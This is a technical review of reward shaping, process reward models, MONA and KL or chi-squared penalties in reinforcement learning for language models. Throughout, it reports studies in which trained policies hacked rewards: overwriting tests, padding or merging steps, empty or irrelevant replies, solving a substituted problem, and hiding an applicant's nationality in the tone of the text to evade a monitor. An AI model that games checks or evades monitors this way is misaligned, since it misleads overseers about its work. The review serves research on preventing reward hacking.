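Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen notes the stronger result that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, Φ(s). The gap in value between any two policies therefore doesn't change, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This makes the true reward plus potential-based shaping a useful proxy that is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, even over all stochastic policies.

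The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore lets a model that processes images and text guide the potential, since the model's mistakes cannot change which policy is best. However, the final potential must be zero. Otherwise, an agent could collect 15 by ending an episode in a promising state with a potential of 15, which is more than the 10 it would get for reaching the goal.

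Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. The same paper states that the guarantee survives such changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on the predicted length of the rest of a language model's answer, recommends a fixed one because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. Much depends on which value is subtracted when the agent leaves a state. If it is the value that was added when the agent entered, the sum still telescopes. If the designers update the potential in between and subtract the new value, a remainder is left, and the agent may be able to collect it.

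A language model cannot loop as the bicycle did, because its text only gets longer and it never returns to an earlier state. But a bonus for every step can still make it write more steps. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, all complete answers to a prompt receive the same total bonus, regardless of length. Step scores from a learned model are not guaranteed to have this property unless each score is the difference in potential between consecutive states.

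### Bonuses without the guarantee

Many designers use rewards that lack this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses. Language models now write some of these bonuses, in systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that both systems use dense rewards of a general form, so a bad output from the language model can change the optimal policy.

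The harm a bonus can do depends partly on how often the agent can collect it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes bonuses available at every step, which can reward an agent for prolonging the episode, from a bonus that it can collect only once, at a milestone. A milestone bonus limits the damage but can still reverse a close choice. If one route earns 10 and another earns 9.5 plus a milestone bonus of 1, the second route has the higher total, 10.5.

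A bonus that is not potential-based can also be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To use these other changes safely, a designer has to know a good deal about what the agent can do and what reward it would get, whereas potential-based bonuses require no such knowledge.

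### When a bug pays more than the goal

Potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of policies under the reward it is added to, even when that ordering is wrong. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, exploiting a software bug gives 12, and either one ends the episode. If the starting state has a potential of 4, the totals with shaping and no discounting are 6 for the goal and 8 for the bug. If the designer gave the last state before the goal a potential of 100 to draw the agent there, the agent would gain that potential on the way and lose it on the final step. The bug's total would still be higher by 2, as it would be under any other choice of potential.

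Amodei and colleagues observe that, from the agent's point of view, a bug is part of how the environment works, and that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. If sliding and flipping were the best policies under those rewards, adding potential-based rewards for walking and stacking would not have changed that.

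If the designers added a potential for progress around the course to the game's score, the boat would still earn the most reward by staying in the lagoon, because the targets there would give the same points as before. The designers would have to replace the score, for example with a reward for finishing the race. The potential could then help the agent learn to finish.

A designer who knows about the bug can deduct 5 from its reward, leaving it worth 7 and making the goal the better choice. This deduction works because it changes which policy is optimal, so it isn't potential-based. But somebody has to find the bug and judge it first, and adding denser rewards on the way to the goal doesn't remove that need.

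In recent work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences, "reward shaping" often instead means rescaling the score that a reward model gives to a whole answer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid to the difference, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers that score 1 and 6 points above the reference get about 0.73 and 0.998, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 to about 0.27. This weakens the incentive to pursue an overrated answer, so a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can more easily outweigh it. But the method adds no intermediate reward, and the overrated answer still scores highest. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about capping rewards, which can prevent strategies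 that depend on a rare, enormous reward but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

### The effect on learning speed

Potential-based shaping can make learning much faster, and a result about Q-learning helps to explain how. Q-learning estimates the Q-value of each action and corrects the estimate after every step. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same corrections as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). The two learners also behave identically under the usual rules for choosing actions. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the learner gradually corrects from experience.

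Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, starting with estimates that are too high reduces this to polynomial time.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the value of each square as minus its distance from the goal in moves, divided by 0.8. When this estimate is used as the potential, moving one square closer to the goal raises the potential by 1.25. Without shaping, attempts to move towards the goal and away from it both give an immediate reward of −1, and they differ only in the rewards that come later. With shaping, away from the walls, the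 immediate reward averages 0 for an attempt to move closer and −2 for an attempt to move away.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Every optimal action would then receive zero reward on average, and every mistake would immediately be penalized by the amount it loses in the long run. An action's average shaped reward would be its advantage under the best policy. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for advantages therefore follows the same logic. Adding up advantages preserves the best policy because they are ordinary rewards with potential-based shaping.

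The theorem concerns the best policy, but training in practice stops long before finding it, so speed can still affect which policy the agent learns. A good potential might lead the agent to the goal before it finds the bug, while a different one might lead it to the bug early on.

Potential-based shaping does not speed up every training method. Some popular methods for training language models add up the rewards for each answer and compare the total with those of other answers to the same prompt. Without discounting, shaping changes all of these totals by the same amount, so the comparison does not change. Shaping can help only if the method gives separate credit to different steps.

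For such methods, the spread of the totals matters more. Razin, Wang and colleagues studied policy-gradient training on a reward model's scores for whole answers in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Let V be the variance of those scores over the starting policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the prompts. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so dividing V by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training very slow if it gives almost equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce.

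The same formula gives one reason why learning from pass/fail rewards is slow on hard tasks. V is 0.25 for a policy that passes half the time but about 0.0001 for one that passes once in 10,000 attempts, which makes the bound about 14 times higher. Partial credit can help by distinguishing between attempts that would otherwise all score zero.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and measured true reward with a gold reward model. They also made a version of the gold model that kept all its rankings, and so was perfectly accurate, but squeezed the scores together. This version raised true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, an inaccurate reward model could even beat the gold model. But with longer training,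 true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

The experiment also provides some evidence about coverage, because the reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the starting policy. The model trained without such data was the most accurate of the five on answers from an existing dataset (76%) but the least accurate on the policy's own answers (59%). Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Training on more of the policy's own answers also doubled the variance of the scores, from 0.31 to 0.63, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. But higher variance makes the reward model's score rise faster during policy training, while accuracy on the policy's own answers makes true reward more likely to rise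 too.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) directly compared sparse and dense rewards. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. When they gave credit for each test passed instead of all-or-nothing credit, hacking took hold slightly but not significantly later, and it ended at about the same level. Per-test credit is still a single score at the end of the episode, and a program that replaces the tests can earn full marks under either rule.

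## Learned models that score each step

Giving a program credit for each test it passes still produces only one score per program. To score the intermediate steps, designers usually train a process reward model (PRM). Potential-based shaping needs someone to estimate how promising each state is, whereas a PRM learns to score steps from labelled examples. This makes dense rewards available for tasks such as long mathematical solutions, where nobody could write a formula for the value of a half-finished attempt.

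### Training a PRM and using it as a reward

A PRM takes a problem and a partly written solution and returns a score for the latest step, which is usually a line or a paragraph. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built the PRM in *Stop Summation* from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score, and trained the model to classify steps as correct or incorrect. The labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to roughly 12,000 problems.

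Other PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will reach the right answer if continued from a given step. These estimates are Q-values, and Jia and colleagues showed that adding them up can mislead training.

The PRM normally stays frozen during reinforcement learning. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, the PRM scores every step, and a rule converts the scores into credit for each step. Training then makes steps with above-average credit more likely. The scores of a frozen reward model add no feedback, so coverage stays the same while the policy changes.

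### The case for finer signals

The best-known evidence for PRMs is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K. They sampled many solutions to each problem and used reward models to pick one. A PRM picked correct solutions more often than a reward model trained only on final answers. Cheng and colleagues' PRM also helped pick solutions. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 42.4% of the time with one attempt. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and taking the answer the PRM scored highest raised it to 62.6%.

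Lightman and colleagues only used their PRM to rank finished solutions, which tests it much less severely than training a policy against it. Suppose a policy produces a reply that the PRM badly overrates once in a million attempts. The chance that this reply is among 1,024 samples is about 0.1%, so the PRM's mistake hardly ever affects the ranking. A training run of 500 steps with 512 solutions each, the size that Cheng and colleagues used, would have about a 23% chance of producing the reply even if the policy never changed, and training makes the reply more common once it appears.

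Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that finer signals should also reduce exploitation during training, because supervising local steps leaves the policy fewer loopholes. A reward for the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, so a policy can learn to guess and invent the reasoning. A PRM penalises the invalid step even when the answer happens to be right. This argument is convincing for exploits that contain a step the PRM scores as bad. But the PRM offers no protection against steps it overrates, and each extra score is another place where the policy can gain reward from such an error.

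Step scores speed up learning. Cheng and colleagues' policies trained with step scores reached a given accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps needed by a policy rewarded only for correct final answers.

### Adding the scores, averaging them or taking the lowest

A PRM returns a list of scores, and training needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the policy can write three replies. The first is a correct solution whose five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The second is a wrong solution whose error scores 0.1, padded with ten harmless remarks that score 0.9 each. The third is a single true sentence about the problem, and it scores 0.95.

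| Reply | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, 5 steps | 4.4 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Padded wrong solution, 11 steps | 9.1 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| One true sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum favours the padded solution, because every harmless remark adds 0.9. The lowest score correctly ranks that solution last, but ranks the single sentence first. The average also ranks the single sentence first, and padding can raise it. With 40 harmless remarks instead of ten, the wrong solution would average slightly more than 0.88 and overtake the correct one. Every score here could still be an accurate judgement of its own step. More step labels, on these replies or on others, wouldn't change the rankings.

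Cheng and colleagues encountered the problem with summing scores. Their PRM gave high scores to opening steps that planned the solution, and policies learned to plan without solving anything. One solution from their training data had three planning steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end. This sum was 2.54 at the first step and 0.82 at the third, but −0.17 at the fourth and −1.07 at the fifth, which contained the first error. Training therefore made the planning steps more likely and the steps after them less likely.

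With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on sums of step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

The proposed remedy, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that point on and gives no credit to steps after the worst one, so the credit can no longer grow with the number of steps. In the nine-step solution, a softened version of this rule made all nine steps less likely, and the first incorrect step most of all. The same policy now trained stably for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy rewarded only for correct final answers. Both rules used the same PRM, so the early collapse came from how the step scores were combined.

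In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in averages. Their PRM is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. In one experiment, the reward for a Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy gave 60% of the weight to the overall verdict and 40% to the fraction of steps judged correct. The policy learned to split simple operations, such as additions, into several steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four they tried with this PRM.

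For a solution with one incorrect step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.01. But the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When all 16 get the same overall verdict, their rewards differ only because of the step fraction, and the division scales even tiny differences up to normal size.

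In both studies, some policies instead put the whole solution into a single step. Both training methods subtracted an average step score from each step's score. Suppose each solution's step scores add up to 0.8 and the average step score is 0.1. A solution with eight steps is left with 0.8 − 8 × 0.1 = 0, while a solution with one step is left with 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by subtracting an amount that does not depend on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues attributed the problem more to another part of their formula, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, so that a single correct step received the full 1. In either case, the problem came from how the step scores were combined, though their PRM made it worse by usually accepting the first part of the merged step.

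When the reward is the lowest step score, a policy can exploit it by writing a single true sentence. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM that looks for the first error. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error for the PRM to penalize, so a reward that wrongly treats a lack of errors as a solution gives it a full score.

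In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues used gradient search to look for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise this PRM's scores for flawed solutions, but the search failed. They credited the lowest-score rule, because the flawed step still kept the overall score low. Unlike the search, a policy in training can leave the solution out.

### Scores for unfamiliar behaviour

In other runs, the PRM's scores were themselves wrong. Tiwari and colleagues trained the same policy with a second PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success. They used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

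The researchers tested what the PRM was rewarding by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but little of it is likely to have come from correct reasoning, given the accuracy on the training problems.

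An ordinary robustness test did not reveal this problem. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased existing solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork PRM nearly always changed by less than 0.1. Style made a large difference only after training had found a style that the PRM overrated. The immediate fault was the PRM's poor accuracy on behaviour that became common only during training, which points to a lack of coverage. The experiment was also a harsh test, because a policy that almost never solves a problem gives training very little correct work to reinforce. A more capable policy might turn to exploits more slowly.

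Rahman and colleagues found a clearer failure of coverage when they used only their PRM's overall verdict as the reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the set problem and then add a different problem that it could solve. The PRM, which had been trained on single problems with single solutions, judged the added one. Judging every step did not prevent this. A reward model that judged only the whole answer also collapsed, but later, at about step 400.

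They stopped this by giving no reward to any reply with more than one answer or with text after the answer. The rule is also feedback on the new behaviour, since somebody had to look at the replies, judge them to be bad and write that judgement as code. With the rule in place, using the overall verdict as the reward raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers.

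That result is good evidence for PRMs, but not specifically for denser verdicts. On three of the benchmarks, a version that gave step verdicts without explanations led to 34.0% accuracy, barely more than the 33.5% from a reward model that judged only the whole answer. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 41.1%. A reward that kept credit only where the step verdict agreed with the overall verdict reached 44.0%. However, without a penalty for extra steps, this reward also encouraged the policy to write ever longer solutions, in which the PRM found few of the errors.

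Even with the lowest-score rule, Cheng and colleagues' policy began to exploit their PRM at training step 270. It replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. They saw exploitation in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They blame the PRM's design, because it scores each step using only the text so far and can't take into account that no solution follows. Poor coverage probably contributed too, since a dataset of attempted solutions is unlikely to contain many replies like "Happy Birthday".

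Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems made these runs stable and raised the benchmark average to 53.3%. These checks are very sparse, but they test the policy's current responses, and a response of "Thank you" fails them.

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the final-answer check. Training collapsed within five steps. According to Cheng and colleagues, the PRM could in principle have caught the repetition but had no such text in its training data. Withholding the reward when a program detected repetition helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the PRM as the policy changes. Deliberately searching for varied failures could also supply missing examples.

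### The same solutions with different labels

If only coverage mattered, two PRMs trained on the same solutions should fail in the same way. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two such PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter language model, using the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels, while the unsupervised one used no labels.

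The unsupervised PRM learns to guess where the first error in a solution is. Each guess is written as a plus or minus sign after every step, and the original language model computes how probable those signs are. It does this for about 13 solutions at a time, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Training pushes the PRM towards the guesses to which the language model assigns the highest overall probability.

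The two PRMs ranked solutions about equally well. When they chose the best of eight, the average accuracy was 60.0% with the supervised PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. They behaved very differently as rewards, although both used Cheng and colleagues' lowest-score rule.

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exploitation in under 50 iterations | None in 532 iterations |
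| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Exploitation after several hundred iterations | None in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty replies from about iteration 30 | A single opening step from about iteration 100 |

On the smallest policy, the unsupervised PRM also beat a reward for correct final answers by about 4 percentage points, averaged over three benchmarks.

The supervised PRM assigned a score of about 0.65 to an empty reply, which is plainly an error. The unsupervised PRM gave scores of 0.94 to 0.99 to replies that began a correct solution and then stopped. Those scores are reasonable for the individual steps, so this failure again comes from how the scores were combined.

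Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. When this PRM supplied the reward for Qwen2.5-7B, the policy no longer gave empty replies and instead wrote entire solutions as one long step. The labels, rather than the training method, therefore seem to determine which exploit appears. The supervised PRM and this third one both learned from step labels on the same solutions, so neither density nor coverage can explain why policies exploited them differently. The content of the labels affected how the PRMs extrapolated to replies unlike any in the dataset, but the study does not explain why.

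The result also casts doubt on Cheng and colleagues' view that exploitation is inevitable with PRMs of this design. The unsupervised PRM also scores each step without using later steps, yet two policies finished training without exploiting it, though longer training might have changed that.

The final-answer check was less reliable here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Adding it to a tenth of the problems did not consistently delay exploitation, and with the supervised PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exploitation began earlier. The reward weights may be part of the reason. An extra reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems adds at most 0.1 on average, while an empty reply earned about 0.65 on every problem. If the policy can't tell which problems have the check, an empty reply earns more on average than a correct solution whose lowest step score is below about 0.55.

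### Training each step for its own approval

In the methods discussed so far, dense scores change the reward, but the policy still maximises it over a whole solution. The strongest argument for density is that it also makes it possible to stop maximising over the whole solution. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

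In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Training can therefore discover a first step whose only use is to make a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA gives each step credit only for its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. In state s, the policy learns to choose the action a that maximises

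r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

with no term for later rewards. Without the approval, the policy would have no reason to do any groundwork, so the method usually depends on feedback at every step.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program, which is graded on those tests. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but hardly notices whether they are thorough, so thorough tests score 0.82 and trivial ones 0.80. The agent's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests with the sum of both scores, so it favours trivial tests (0.80 + 1.00 = 1.80) over thorough ones (0.82 + 0.60 = 1.42). MONA rewards that choice with the overseer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests (0.82 against 0.80) even if the overseer doesn't know that the exploit exists.

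Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. When an ordinary agent takes an action, it has an incentive to influence the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. The theorem concerns the incentives that training creates, so a policy could still carry out a multi-step exploit it had learned some other way.

They tested the method in three settings. The first was close to the coding example, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the policy. They told the model to write poor programs at first, so that training had something to improve. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests with trivial solutions. The solutions earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but did better on the separate tests.

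In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

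The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The agent learned this exploit under ordinary training but not under MONA.

In the two language-model settings, ordinary training and MONA received exactly the same step rewards, so dense feedback alone did not prevent the exploits. In one loan experiment, an accidental sign error turned the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality into a reward, and ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. MONA prevented the exploits by cutting the link between early steps and later rewards. That is practical only when something else can guide the early steps, as dense feedback does.

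The approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The policy learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the text, and the exploit returned. This requirement rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps, including the common method of restarting a policy from each step and counting successes.

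MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the coding setting, the model can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. If the overseer were one of the PRMs above, an empty reply or a promise to solve the problem step by step would still earn a high score immediately. Preventing this requires a PRM that scores those replies accurately, either because the feedback covers them or because the PRM happens to extrapolate well. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect if designers make the steps small enough to evaluate.

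MONA reduces performance because the policy has no incentive to learn a good plan whose value the overseer cannot foresee. The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until later in the match. The paper does not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits it describes as detectable and of limited harm. As a compromise, designers can credit each step with rewards that arrive a few steps later. In the grid experiment, agents with less accurate approval needed this longer horizon to complete the task at all, but when it was lengthened further, agents blocked the camera again.

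## Keeping the policy in states that feedback covers

A process reward model that gives an empty reply a score of 0.65 does no damage until the policy starts writing empty replies. Designers can correct the score by labelling such replies, or they can improve coverage without new feedback by keeping the policy close to behaviour that people have already judged.

### How true reward changes with distance

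The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as this divergence grows. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

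With both methods, true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure true reward from the starting policy's level. Two simple formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, and its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which would make β largely a measure of poor coverage.

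Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised true reward and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not increase the true reward the policy achieved at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Designers often compute the penalty at every token, which makes it a dense signal, but it contains no information about true reward.

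The safe distance depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

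where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies however good the labels are. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. The limit from M comes from coverage. Comparisons provide no information about an answer that appears in none of them, so the policy can gain only by choosing well among the answers that do appear. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

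In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew almost exactly in line with √log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model). A fit to log M was nearly as good (0.990), but a fit to √M was much worse (0.803). However, the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a pool of 8,192 per prompt and did not train a policy. They therefore could not test behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, which is where the worst exploits may be.

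### Proxies that are right about familiar behaviour

A fixed KL budget doesn't depend on how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) links the two. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy and true reward can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns.

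In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, a few computer-controlled cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depends on commuting time. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to stop a car on the motorway's entry ramp. This let traffic on the main road flow freely while everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

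For a learned reward model, labels on the base policy's behaviour are enough to establish the correlation. If the model's mean squared error there is at most 10% of the variance of true reward, r is at least 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy then satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

with each gain expressed in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², comes from the ratio of how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and action. It is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The concentrability coefficient is the largest value of the same ratio.

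The bound holds because the proxy reward can be split into two parts. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, one part is r times the true reward. The other part is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of this second part by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from an increase in true reward.

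Training can therefore maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. In the earlier example, the honest route is worth 0.8, the lazy route 0.3 and the loophole 0, but the unlabelled loophole still has a proxy reward of 1.0. If the base policy takes the honest and lazy routes 49.5% of the time each and the loophole 1% of the time, r is about 0.92 and λ is about 0.097.

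| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Always honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Always loophole | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The honest route now ranks first, even though nobody has labelled the loophole. If the loophole were a hundred times rarer, its penalty would still be about 1, because a larger χ² would offset the higher correlation. But the penalty on the honest route would fall to 0.01.

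A KL penalty could also rank the honest route first, but it responds less to rare behaviour because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. In this example, the KL divergence is 0.7 nats for the honest policy and 4.6 for the loophole policy, while the χ² divergences are 1 and 99.

### Visited states and chosen actions

In language-model training, the KL penalty compares the actions the two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the states and actions the policies visit, because small changes in behaviour can add up.

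Suppose a base policy leaves a safe state with probability 1% at each step and can never return. A new policy leaves with probability 2%. The average KL divergence between their action choices is only 0.0017 nats per step. But over 100 steps, the share of time spent in the safe state falls from 63% to 43%, and the KL divergence between the two distributions of visited states is about 0.08 nats, nearly fifty times as large. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty on action choices alone cannot guarantee that a policy with a better penalised score is at least as good as the base policy. This holds for KL, χ² or any similar divergence.

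When a chatbot answers a single prompt, a KL penalty on its actions is equivalent to one on the states it visits, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The two penalties differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the next state also depends on the outside world.

The divergence between the states the two policies visit is hard to calculate directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the policies' states and actions apart, and they use its output to estimate the ratio of their frequencies under the two policies. The discriminator needs samples of both policies' behaviour but no labels.

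They tested the method in five environments, including the traffic simulation. In a simulated pandemic, the policy set lockdown levels, and the proxy left out political costs. In a diabetes simulation, the policy gave insulin to a patient, and the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared watered. In the fifth environment, a language model trained on a small reward model while a larger one measured true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

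| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

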